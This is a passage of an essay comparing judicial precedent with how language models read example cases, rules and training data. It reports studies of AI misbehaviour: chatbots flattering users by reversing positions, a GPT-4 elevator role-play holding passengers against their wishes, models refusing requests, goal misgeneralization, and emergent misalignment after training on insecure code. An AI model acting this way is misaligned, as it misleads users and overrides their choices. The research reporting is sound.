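The selection effect also lowers the 12% figure, because the Court seldom hears a dispute that a precedent plainly settles. A dissenter who accepts the precedent by voting not to hear such a case is not counted. But some of the votes in the 12% may come from justices who had simply changed their minds.

Spaeth and Segal published an earlier version of the study in 1996, and other political scientists disputed it in the same journal. Saul Brenner and Marc Stier found considerably more deference to precedent among justices near the center of the Court. This makes sense, since a justice who detests a decision has the strongest reason to keep fighting it. Jack Knight and Lee Epstein made a more basic objection. They argued that a norm of respecting precedent can limit what justices do even when few of them switch sides,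 and pointed out that lawyers fill their briefs with precedents, justices raise precedents in their private discussions, and the Court seldom overrules its precedents. Spaeth and Segal were right not to be satisfied with this, because lawyers would also fill their briefs with precedents if citing them were only a polite convention that had no effect on decisions.

Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman tested the influence of precedent without relying on dissenters. In *Does Legal Doctrine Matter?* (2008), they collected positions that presidents and members of Congress had taken on Supreme Court cases. Politicians have policy views but no duty to follow precedent. If a justice usually agrees with certain senators but disagrees with them when a precedent supports the other side, the precedent may explain the difference. Bailey and Maltzman found that precedent and other legal principles did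 influence the justices, though some much more than others. Their method assumes that politicians say what they think about a case, but some may be saying what their voters think.

### Justice Stewart and the other exceptions

Schauer accepts that precedent has rarely constrained the Supreme Court. In *Roe v. Wade*, Justice Stewart relied on *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the contraception decision he had opposed, and Schauer treats this as one of the exceptions. Spaeth and Segal designed their method to find votes like Stewart's.

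Stewart's vote is good evidence that a precedent can affect a justice who opposed it, but poor evidence that *Griswold* left him no choice. Many people think the differences between abortion and contraception matter. Stewart could have confined *Griswold* to contraceptives, or to married couples, without anyone accusing him of disobeying it. Instead, he gave a precedent he disliked a broader reading than he had to. Either he thought accepting defeat meant applying the precedent generously, or he had come to want the result in *Roe* and used *Griswold* to reach it. His own explanation supports the first possibility, but the votes can't rule out the second.

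Some of the other exceptions are clearer. Justice Byron White dissented in 1966 from *Miranda v. Arizona*, which required the police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them. In 1981 he wrote the Court's opinion in *Edwards v. Arizona*, which strengthened the protection for suspects who ask for a lawyer. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in 2000 when the Court held that juries, not judges, must find the facts that raise a defendant's maximum sentence. Two years later he voted to apply that decision to death sentences, saying he still thought it was wrong but that it was now the law.

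Chief Justice John Roberts did something similar in 2020. Four years earlier, he had dissented when the Court struck down a Texas law that required abortion doctors to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. When a nearly identical Louisiana law came before the Court, he followed that precedent and voted to strike the law down, though he wrote that he still believed the Texas case was wrongly decided. He read the precedent narrowly, however, and refused to adopt its method of weighing a law's benefits against its burdens.

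Schauer is more cautious about *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), in which Chief Justice William Rehnquist, a longstanding critic of *Miranda*, wrote the opinion that kept it in force. Congress had tried to replace *Miranda* with a statute, and the justices may have cared less about following precedent than about showing Congress that it could not overrule them.

A single justice who follows a precedent despite disagreeing with it does not protect it for long if the others will not do the same. In 2018, Schauer used abortion as an example of a question that a precedent answers exactly. A court reviewing a state's complete ban on abortion would face the same question as in *Roe*, not merely a similar one. In 2022 the Court overruled *Roe*. The justices who wanted a different answer had the votes, so they did not need to read it narrowly or distinguish it.

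### How often the Court changes its mind

Openly discarding a precedent is still unusual. In *Stare Indecisis* (1995), Brenner and Spaeth counted roughly 150 precedents that the Supreme Court formally altered between 1946 and 1992, or about three a year. The justices' votes on whether to alter a precedent largely matched their ideologies, with liberals voting to discard conservative decisions and conservatives voting to discard liberal ones.

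The low rate of overruling, three a year, is weak evidence that precedent constrains the justices, and the ideological pattern in their votes is weak evidence that it doesn't. Justices who can distinguish a precedent have little need to overrule it, so Llewellyn would have predicted a low rate. And if the justices overruled only decisions they were confident were wrong, their votes would still match their ideologies, because liberals and conservatives disagree about which decisions are wrong.

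Researchers now study all the ways the Supreme Court treats its earlier decisions, including limiting and criticizing them. In *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Cape and Kastellec (2026) use these negative treatments to infer which justices control an opinion's content. They measure the ideological distance between the court that set a precedent and the court that later treats it negatively. Their method relies on a link between this distance and negative treatment, which is roughly what a realist would expect.

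### Do landmark decisions reorganize the votes?

A precedent might influence justices by changing which facts they pay attention to, even if it doesn't make any of them switch sides. Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer proposed this in *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making* (2002). They studied free speech cases before and after 1972, when the Court announced that restrictions based on the content of speech need a much stronger justification than others. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of a case affected the justices' votes, allowing for ideology. They found that the features had significantly different effects after 1972, and that whether a restriction depended on content mattered more.

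Jeffrey Lax and Kelly Rader challenged the statistics in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2010). The usual test treats every vote as a separate piece of evidence. But the nine votes in one case concern the same facts, lawyers and arguments, so they tend to move together. If *m* is the number of votes in each case and *ρ* (rho) measures how closely they are related, *n* votes contain only about as much information as

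*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose there are 500 cases with nine votes each and *ρ* is 0.3. The 4,500 votes are then worth about 1,320, and the true margin of error is 1.8 times what the usual test reports. A change that looks three standard errors wide, which researchers would treat as almost certainly real, is only about 1.6 standard errors wide, which they would not.

Lax and Rader avoided this problem with a test that kept the votes in each case together. They randomly assigned the cases to "before" and "after" and checked how often these divisions produced a change as large as the one at the real date. It happened often enough that they found little evidence that the landmark decisions had affected voting. Richards and Kritzer published a reply defending their theory, but the objection to counting nine related votes as nine independent observations is hard to answer.

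In *Endogenous Jurisprudential Regimes* (2012), Xun Pang and colleagues used a model to find the dates at which voting changed, rather than choosing a landmark case and testing its date. The results were consistent with the theory of jurisprudential regimes for cases on government support for religion and on administrative agencies, but gave it little support for cases on free speech or police searches.

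A real change in voting when the Court announces a new test would show that precedent constrains justices only if it appeared in the votes of those who opposed the test or joined the Court later with other views. The justices who announce a test usually believe in it, and they may be describing how they already intended to vote.

### Courts that have someone above them

The Supreme Court is probably the American court least constrained by precedent, because no court sits above it and it chooses its own cases. Schauer suggests that precedent may matter more in the federal appeals courts and in many state courts, which must take the cases that come to them and hear fewer politically divisive ones.

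Judges on those courts sometimes say plainly that a higher court's precedent compelled their decision. In 1997 Emilio Garza, a federal appeals judge, called the result in an abortion case "inimical to the Constitution" but voted for it because a Supreme Court precedent applied directly. Spamann and colleagues, who found so little effect in their own experiment, write that every American court had respected *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry, including courts that had earlier ruled the other way. The courts that had ruled the other way come close to providing the missing comparison, because their decisions both with and without the precedent are on record.

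Studies of many cases have found that judges rarely disobey precedent openly. In 1990, Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan examined how federal appeals courts had responded to *Miranda* and to *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 decision that made it much harder for public officials to win libel suits. The appeals courts complied with both almost without exception. The libel decision changed who won, but *Miranda* had much less effect on whether defendants won their appeals. A court can apply *Miranda* faithfully and still rule against the defendant because the police obeyed it or the confession made no difference.

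In *The Hierarchy of Justice* (1994), Songer, Segal and Charles Cameron studied search-and-seizure cases, in which defendants claim that the police obtained evidence illegally. When the Supreme Court became more favorable to the police, the appeals courts generally did too. But the appeals judges' own politics also affected their decisions when the facts of a case left them some freedom.

The largest of these studies is *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2010), by Chad Westerland and colleagues. They took a random sample of 500 Supreme Court decisions and examined more than 10,000 later treatments of them in the appeals courts. The appeals courts treated a decision much more harshly when the current justices were ideologically distant from those who had made it. After the study controlled for that distance, the appeals judges' own ideology did not help to explain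 how they treated the decision.

This is strong evidence of obedience, but the judges seem to have been obeying the current Supreme Court rather than the old case. On the orthodox view, a precedent keeps its full force until the higher court overrules it. When the justices lose interest in a precedent, appeals judges apparently notice and start to limit it themselves, which is closer to Holmes's and Llewellyn's idea that lawyers predict what courts will do.

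Fear of reversal may not be the main reason lower-court judges follow precedent. The Supreme Court reviews so few cases that an appeals judge who quietly ignored a precedent would usually get away with it. In 2003, David Klein and Robert Hume tested whether fear explains compliance, using search-and-seizure cases. If it did, judges should comply most carefully when the Supreme Court is most likely to step in, but Klein and Hume found little sign of this. Many judges may follow higher courts because they think it is their job, a motive the realists tended to underrate.

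Judges follow precedent less when it leaves more to their judgment. In 1984 the Supreme Court told judges to accept a government agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, an instruction it withdrew in 2024. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied how the federal appeals court in Washington applied this instruction. They focused on cases where deferring to the agency would produce a result that most of the three judges probably disliked. The judges followed the instruction 33% of the time when presidents of the same party had appointed all three, and 62% of the time when a president of the other party had appointed one of them.

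Precedent seems to constrain judges much more when a colleague is ready to write an embarrassing dissent. This suggests that the laboratory experiments, in which every judge decided alone, understate the effect of precedent in appeal courts. It also suggests that the judges in the majority could have followed the doctrine in many cases where, without such a colleague, they did not.

In 2025 some Supreme Court justices complained that lower courts were disobeying them. The Court had issued a series of short emergency orders in disputes about the Trump administration's policies, often with little explanation. An April order allowed the government to stop paying certain education grants. William Young, a federal trial judge in Boston, later ruled against the government in a dispute about canceled medical research grants. In August Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that lower court judges are "never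 free to defy" the Supreme Court's decisions. Young apologized from the bench and said he had not realized that such orders were precedents. But four of the nine justices, including the Chief Justice, would have left his entire ruling in place, so they evidently did not think the April order had settled the case.

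## Do language models follow the precedents and example cases they are given?

Unlike a judge, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can decide the same case any number of times, with and without a precedent, starting afresh each time. How models treat past cases also matters in practice, because a business can give a model old decisions to follow when it answers customers, and developers put example cases in the documents that describe how they want a model to behave.

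Realists argued that if a past case can be read strictly or loosely, and nothing in the case settles which reading is right, something else must determine the choice. Llewellyn thought judges chose according to whether they welcomed the precedent. A model's choice might depend on what the user seems to want, the wording of the question, or a habit left over from training. A skeptic would therefore expect a model to discuss the precedent every time but follow it mainly when these other influences already favor the same result.

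### A model that ignored the general's remorse

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used to test federal judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not, the reverse of the result with the judges. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, by telling it to consider sympathy. These attempts failed. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

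This counts against the simplest version of the skeptic's prediction. GPT-4o could have distinguished either of the two weak precedents or dismissed the helpful words in it as dicta, but its decisions depended heavily on which precedent it received. In Llewellyn's terms, it seems to have taken the loose view of whichever one it was given.

Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeats Klerman and Spamann's experiment about which state's law covers a car accident. GPT-5 applied the correct law in 100% of cases, whether it had to use Wyoming's fixed rule or South Dakota's looser standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The judges applied the correct law in 52% of cases by Posner and Saran's count. They counted every departure from the law as an error, but acknowledged that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives her.

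The second experiment tested rules and standards, not precedent, so the models did not have to decide what an old case stood for. Each experiment also posed one clear legal question, and a model that answers such a question reliably might still be easy to steer in a dispute like *MacPherson*, with a line of contested cases to choose from. Both experiments had been public for years when the companies trained these models, so their training data may have included them. But a model that copied the published results would have decided like the judges.

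Posner offered an explanation in an April 2026 lecture. He said models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions without seeing what really moved the judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* This fits the war crimes experiment well, since a program trained on written reasons like those judges' would learn to give weight to precedent and ignore character.

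Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, as Frank had said about judges. GPT-4o's statement that remorse is legally irrelevant is therefore weak evidence that remorse had no effect. Better evidence is that its decisions stayed much the same when the description of the general changed.

### Originalism on request

Other researchers have found models much easier to sway. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked two chatbots whether the Third Amendment would stop a state governor from moving into someone's home. The amendment forbids the government to quarter soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude, made by Anthropic, answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from this kind of intrusion by the government. ChatGPT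 had read the text strictly and Claude had read it loosely, and neither had made an obvious mistake.

They then had both chatbots decide two recent Supreme Court cases, one about abortion and one about race in college admissions. With no instructions about method, the chatbots followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action, although the real Court had done the opposite. They reached the same results when told to decide as liberal judges who think the Constitution's meaning develops over time. When told to decide as originalists, who think the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted, the chatbots overruled the precedents.

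Finally, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden challenged each answer from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could have made. They report that both models reversed themselves in every case.

The counterarguments reversed both decisions to keep the precedents and decisions to overrule them, so the last argument prevailed either way. If the counterarguments had succeeded on their merits, they should have worked better against wrong decisions than against right ones. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A precedent does not constrain a model much if the model abandons it whenever someone objects.

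The simulation was small, however, and both models are now several generations old. It also had the models act as the Supreme Court, which may overrule its own precedents. A model that is quick to overrule in that role could still follow a higher court's decision when told to act as a trial judge.

These results can be reconciled with Posner and Saran's. Posner and Saran wanted a man's remorse to affect GPT-4o's answer to a question about the law of aiding and abetting, an influence hardly any lawyer would defend in an opinion. Coan and Surden asked for originalism, which several Supreme Court justices practice. Perhaps models resist influences that legal writing treats as improper and yield to those it treats as proper. If so, Llewellyn's argument applies to them with some force, because he argued that lawyers regard the strict and loose views of a precedent as equally proper. A model could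 disregard sympathetic facts and still read a case whichever way the user preferred.

Neither study tested this, which would require giving a model a reason to avoid a precedent and seeing whether the model distinguished it. The war crimes appeal could not serve as that test because the general's character did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, and so gave it no apparent reason to avoid either precedent.

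The experiment needs a pressure that models respond to, such as the wishes of the person asking. Suppose Quill, the bicycle repairer with the warning sign, asks a chatbot whether *Moss v. Pell* applies to him and makes clear that he hopes it does not. His customer asks the same question and makes clear the opposite hope. If the chatbot distinguishes the case for Quill and applies it for the customer, it is treating precedent as Llewellyn said advocates do. If it gives both the same answer, the precedent has some influence on its answer.

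### The person who asks the question

Some judges hope that a model can reduce how much their own views affect their reading of legal texts. In 2024, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested asking chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether an insurance policy covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) think this hope is mistaken.

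Pruss and Allen discuss the rule against vehicles in a park, which Hart had used to explain open texture. Other researchers have found that models' answers about which things are vehicles match fairly well with those of 2,800 English speakers in a survey. Pruss and Allen are willing to assume that the match could become very close. But they argue that a judge would still have to decide whether popular usage should determine if the park may keep out baby strollers. They see this as a question about what the law ought to do, which cannot be answered with data about language.

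Pruss and Allen write about statutes and contracts, but the problem is at least as bad with precedents. A judge who wants to apply *Moss v. Pell* to Quill can ask a model whether both repairers took charge of goods for pay, while one who wants to avoid the case can ask whether Moss, like Quill's customer, had read a warning. The model could answer both questions correctly, and each judge would have support for the result she already preferred. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment," meaning that when someone removes judgment from one stage of a decision, it reappears at another.

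This is a strong objection to treating a model as a neutral referee, but it doesn't undermine the finding that GPT-4o followed precedent more than judges did. In that experiment, the researchers fixed the question in advance, so nobody could choose a more favorable one.

### A file of old refund decisions

Customer service precedents matter much less than the Supreme Court's, but researchers can vary them freely. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) studies models that decide refund, warranty and insurance requests under a written policy. A search program finds similar past requests and shows them to the model with their recorded outcomes. The paper measures the effect of the outcomes separately from the effect of the facts.

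In close calls, the recorded outcomes of past cases shifted the decisions of all three models tested toward those outcomes. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the shift was tens of points when the past cases were close variants of the new request, and much smaller when they were close variants of a different request under the same policy. A lawyer would hope to see the effect weaken in this way as cases become less alike. Because the recorded outcomes changed the decisions, they constrained the models in the sense used for judges.

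The test used requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the model was in a position like that of a judge with no firm opinion about the pesticide statute. The test doesn't show that a model would follow past decisions that conflicted with its confident reading of the policy. If someone recorded a past decision wrongly, a model that follows it may also refuse a valid claim. Stare decisis gives a court a reason to follow a precedent it thinks is wrong, but a refund department has no such reason to repeat a clerk's typing error.

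In the two models tested for both effects, the facts of past cases pushed decisions in the opposite direction from the outcomes of those cases. Contrast may explain this. For example, if a model is shown an approved refund for a kettle that caught fire, the approval favors a customer whose kettle only leaks, but the fire makes the leak look minor. The two effects can partly cancel out, so someone who measured only the total effect of showing a model past cases might conclude that neither the facts nor the outcomes had much effect.

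Past decisions can also tell a model things that written rules leave out. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared the two on moderating comments in three Reddit communities and rating posts for toxicity as two groups of people would. Their method had three steps:

1. For each new comment, a program found up to fifteen similar past ones.
2. A language model looked at each past comment separately, along with the decision about it, and marked it either as a precedent or as not applicable.
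3. The program derived the new decision from the cases marked as precedents.

The second step is a basic form of following and distinguishing precedents. In four of the five groups, models that worked this way matched the group's own judgments more often than models that read its written guidelines, by 21 to 33 percentage points. In the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

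Llewellyn would probably have expected this result. The guidelines were paper rules, while the past decisions contained the working rules, including unwritten norms. Oliphant would have liked the result even more, because the precedents included outcomes but no opinions.

Chen and Zhang also tried the method on people. Participants marked which past cases applied and then gave a final decision, which did not have to agree with the cases they had marked. When the program derived the decision from the marked cases, accuracy rose by 16 to 23 points in the same four groups. The participants' own final decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had read only the guidelines. So people often accepted that a past case applied and then decided some other way, much as the realists suspected judges of doing. There were only 95 participants, though, and in the fifth group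 the people who decided freely did 20 points better than those with only the guidelines.

Chen and Zhang could not run the free version on a model because all the cases together exceeded the input limit of the models then available. The refund experiment comes close to the free version, and the recorded outcomes still affected the decisions in it.

### What is the tobacco example an example of?

Developers write documents that describe how a model should behave, and models sometimes apply them directly, much as judges apply a statute or a precedent. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out principles and illustrates many of them with sample requests and good and bad answers. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 relies more on explaining the reasons for its guidance, with firm rules for a few matters.

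One of the Model Spec's examples is about a tobacco company. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes it as instructing the model to "create a requested business plan without raising moral concerns." On a strict reading, the example covers only businesses that sell a legal product and want help with planning. On a loose reading, a model should help with any lawful request, however bad for public health, without offering moral opinions.

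The two readings lead to the same result for a brewery that wants a business plan, but to different results for a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues asked five OpenAI models for that essay, and all five refused. The researchers call the tobacco example directly analogous and conclude that the refusals contradicted the Model Spec, which also says that no topic is off limits.

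That is a loose reading. A lawyer defending the refusals could answer that a business plan for a cigarette company need not contain anything false about cigarettes, but an essay on the harm done by vaccines could hardly avoid false claims. The lawyer on the other side would reply that a student assigned one side of a debate isn't lying. Both arguments are sensible, and the example doesn't settle which is right because its drafters had no reason to think about vaccines. Goodhart's material facts have the same problem with Quill's warning sign.

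Explaining the reason for the tobacco example would help show whether it applies to the essay. If the reason is that users dislike lectures, the example governs the tone of an answer and has little to do with whether the model should write the essay at all. If the reason is that a model should help people argue any side of a public controversy, the example covers the essay. Another example, perhaps about a casino, would be consistent with both reasons and so wouldn't show which one is right.

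But as Schauer points out, a reason is always broader than the result it supports. "Users dislike lectures" would also apply to someone who wants cheerful help with a plan to drive home drunk. A developer who explains the reason for an example tells the model which way to generalize, but the model still has to work out how far. Anthropic's approach therefore seems better suited to Oliphant's example of the broken engagement, where the possible rules ran in different directions, than to Radin's list of increasingly broad rules for *MacPherson*.

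### Three graders with one rulebook

Zhang and colleagues measured how open the Model Spec is to interpretation. They gave its full text to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had them grade 5,000 responses by OpenAI models. Claude flagged 48% of the responses as violations or doubtful cases, while the other two flagged about 36% each.

The three pairs of graders agreed 68%, 72% and 77% of the time, or about 72% on average. This is less impressive than it sounds. Graders who flagged responses at random, at these rates, would have agreed about 52% of the time. The real graders therefore achieved

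(72 − 52) / (100 − 52) ≈ 0.42

of the possible improvement over chance. Statisticians call this figure Fleiss' kappa, and usually describe 0.42 as moderate agreement.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. The grader o3 passed it because it contained no false statements. Claude failed it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. One grader read the accuracy requirement more strictly than the other, and it isn't obvious which was right.

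In another case, a user asked the OpenAI model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets a model push back like a conscientious employee. Claude disapproved, citing an exception for transforming text that the user supplies. This disagreement is closer to how Cardozo and Bartlett argued, since each grader cited a passage that supported its view and neither passage referred to the other.

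Each grader was lenient in some cases and harsh in others, as Llewellyn said courts were. But he thought courts changed their approach according to whether they welcomed the precedent, and nothing in these results suggests that the graders were trying to reach particular outcomes. The results give much stronger support to his claim that a text can be read in opposite ways than to his claim about why a reader picks one reading.

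The responses also came from an unusual sample. Zhang and colleagues generated their scenarios by inventing requests that forced a choice between two values. A majority of the graders passed all five OpenAI models in 76% of the scenarios picked at random from this pool, but in only 18% of those on which the OpenAI models had differed most. Someone who saw only the second group would think the Model Spec hardly guided the models, just as someone who reads only appeals would think the law is mostly uncertain. Ordinary requests presumably produce fewer failures than either group.

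### Narrow and broad by default

Models still disagreed a good deal when they judged ordinary conversations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations obeyed 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule about recognizing a right to equality, and another about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85%.

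Requiring all five models to agree is a demanding standard. If each model independently gave the less common answer 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree in about half of the conversations. For them to fail to agree in 85%, each would have to give the less common answer about 32% of the time, so the disagreement about those two rules is serious.

He and colleagues also tested whether models read rules strictly or loosely. They told each model to read a rule narrowly and then broadly, and picked out the conversations in which this reversed the verdict. Then they checked which verdict the model gave without either instruction. All five models tended toward the broad reading, though how strongly depended on the rule. The models always read a rule about reducing risks to humanity's existence broadly, while most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

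So models do seem to have reading habits that don't come from the text. Their general tendency to read broadly also fits GPT-4o's readiness to follow weak precedents in the war crimes appeal, although that was a different model with a different kind of text. Such a habit is a milder problem than the one the realists described, because lawyers could predict and plan around a judge who always read precedents loosely. Llewellyn's readers worried about judges who switched between loose and strict readings.

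A broad reading can still produce odd results. He and colleagues had GPT-4 play an elevator operator bound by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger told it that a deadly virus had led to a lockdown, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept a couple in the elevator for their own safety, although they wanted to go to the lobby. It later let them out because it decided that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

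### Telling a model how to read

Judges have freedom with precedent partly because there is no rule about when to read a case strictly and when to read it loosely. The designer of an AI system can write one. He et al. tested twelve instructions about how to interpret a rule, most of them adapted from the maxims that courts use for statutes, on the five rules that the models disagreed about most. Giving all five models the same instruction generally reduced their disagreement, which was highest or nearly highest for every rule when they had no instruction. Almost any instruction reduced disagreement about some rules, but only a few instructions did so for others.

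He and colleagues also had a model rewrite five rules to make them clearer. They measured disagreement among twelve ways of reading each rule using entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is zero when all the readings agree and one when they split evenly. A rule that a response "must discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty scored 0.265, equivalent to one of the twelve readings differing from the rest in about two out of three conversations. The rewritten rule, that a response must not promote or condone these things, scored 0.027, equivalent to one reading differing in about one conversation out of fifteen.

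The new rule asks for less than the old one. Read strictly, the old rule required every response to discourage torture, so even a soup recipe broke it, and much of the disagreement may have come from conversations that had nothing to do with torture. The new rule allows such responses, but it also allows a neutral answer to someone who asks whether torture is acceptable, which the old rule did not. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, though a lawyer would see a large difference between a duty to oppose something and a duty not to support it.

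He et al. accept that a more consistent rule may not be the one its author intended. They also point out that courts have other ways to control interpretation, including appeals and stare decisis, that the usual methods of training a model on written principles lack. A model applying a rule about harm normally has no record of what it counted as harm in earlier conversations. Chen and Zhang's method would provide that record, keeping the author's broad wording while showing how far earlier decisions had extended it. Rewriting the rule until everyone agrees on its meaning is a riskier way to get consistency, because the result could be clear but far too narrow, like a version of *Moss v. Pell* that protected only customers named Moss.

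## What does an AI learn when it is trained on worked examples?

The models in the refund and moderation experiments read past cases while deciding new ones, as a judge might consult a law report. Developers also use examples earlier, to train the model. A worked example is a sample request together with the answer the developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the sample answers become likely responses to the sample requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the program adjusts the numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model no longer has the examples when people use it, so it can't check the facts of an old case and has only the habits it learned in training.

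Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that training data does for a model what precedent does for a judge. In both law and AI, people use past decisions to control future ones, in situations that nobody foresaw and that might fit several patterns in the old decisions. The comparison is loose for pretraining, when a model first learns from an enormous amount of text, because most of what is on the internet isn't a decision by anyone with authority. It works better for fine-tuning, where a developer has approved each answer. Caputo compares fine-tuning examples to the precedents that bear directly on a case.

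### What a realist would expect

The realists did not write about machines, so these predictions are inferences from their arguments:

1. Many rules fit any set of examples, so the examples do not determine what the model will do in a new case.
2. The reason a developer writes beside an example may not be the reason the model learns.
3. The model's behavior in new cases is better evidence of what it learned than the rule it states.

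The prediction about many rules comes from Cohen. It is the least distinctive of the three, since a statistician who had never heard of legal realism would make it too. The useful question is whether models actually learn rules that their developers would reject, or whether most of the rival rules are as absurd as one about plaintiffs named MacPherson.

Suppose Quill, the bicycle repairer, puts a chatbot on his shop's website and trains it on three sample refusals. Two rules fit all three:

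| Request | Rule against helping people take others' property | Rule against discussing how to remove locks and serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Open the lock on a neighbor's bicycle | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cut the chain on a stranger's bicycle at the station | Refuse | Refuse |
| File the serial number off a found bicycle in order to sell it | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cut the lock on the customer's own bicycle after she lost the key | Help | Refuse |

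Quill wants the chatbot to help the customer who lost her key, but his three examples don't show that it should, and a hundred more refusals of the same kind wouldn't either. Adding an example in which the chatbot explains how to cut her lock would eliminate the rule about locks and serial numbers. But the examples would then also fit a new rule, which is to help anyone who claims to own the bicycle. A thief can satisfy that rule by lying, so Quill needs another example, and he will write it only if he thinks of the thief.

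Researchers at the University of Washington have proposed a systematic way to find such requests. According to Caputo, they collected questions from a legal advice forum and asked legal experts which facts affected the right answer, such as whether the people involved were minors. A language model then wrote new versions of each case with those facts changed, and members of the public judged possible answers to them.

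Caputo objects that the new cases vary only in ways the experts thought of, and that nothing in the collection determines how a model will extend it. If Quill's experts had varied only the type of bicycle, they would never have come up with the lost key. Oliphant had the same difficulty choosing which facts to record. Caputo would let the model vary the cases more freely and have the public decide which differences matter. He would also combine the cases with written principles, so that the cases show what the principles mean. When he wrote, nobody had trained a language model on such a collection.

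### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early demonstration used a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end of the level. It made this mistake less often if they had placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels.

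*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each training level. After training, the program collected coins anywhere, even though its training was just as consistent with a rule to collect coins in the last fifth and ignore them elsewhere. This result counts against the most extreme version of the skeptical argument.

### Eight thousand examples and two motives

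Unlike a program that has only ever played CoinRun, a language model has a great deal of background knowledge to help it choose between rules. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge settles the choice. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. A dispatcher might pick the cheapest ship or follow a charter with seven clauses.

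The researchers first trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on invented documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 sample assignments in which the cheapest ship was also the one the charter required. The researchers then tested them on assignments where the most profitable ship was not the one the charter required. The copy that had read about following the charter chose the required ship 90% of the time, and the copy that had read about maximizing profit chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time.

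The sample assignments fitted both motives, so they cannot explain why the two copies behaved so differently. The result is good evidence for the prediction that examples leave the rule open. It is also consistent with Bloustein's reply to the realists, because background material settled which rule the examples stood for.

Contrary examples weakened the effect of the background. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The first copy then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. They call the documents' influence brittle, but the reversal is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 8,028 assignments were neutral and only the 164 showed what to do when the motives conflicted. A lawyer who found 164 decisions on one side of a question and none on the other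 would also consider it settled.

Before the change, the copy trained on the charter kept following it even when the required ship was expensive. Afterwards, it followed the charter much less as the price rose. The model had apparently learned a compromise between principle and cost that no document or example had described, rather than simply exchanging one rule for the other.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the sample assignments never illustrated. Their examples clearly favored the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses, so the other two appeared only in the documents. A copy of GLM-4.5-Air that had never read about the charter acted as those two clauses required 19% of the time, compared with 53% for a copy that had. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the figures were 26% and 37%. Both models fully learned the five clauses in the examples. The documents included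 stories of dispatchers applying the other two clauses, and replacing these stories with general descriptions weakened the effect further.

### From bad code to bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that had flaws an attacker could exploit. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

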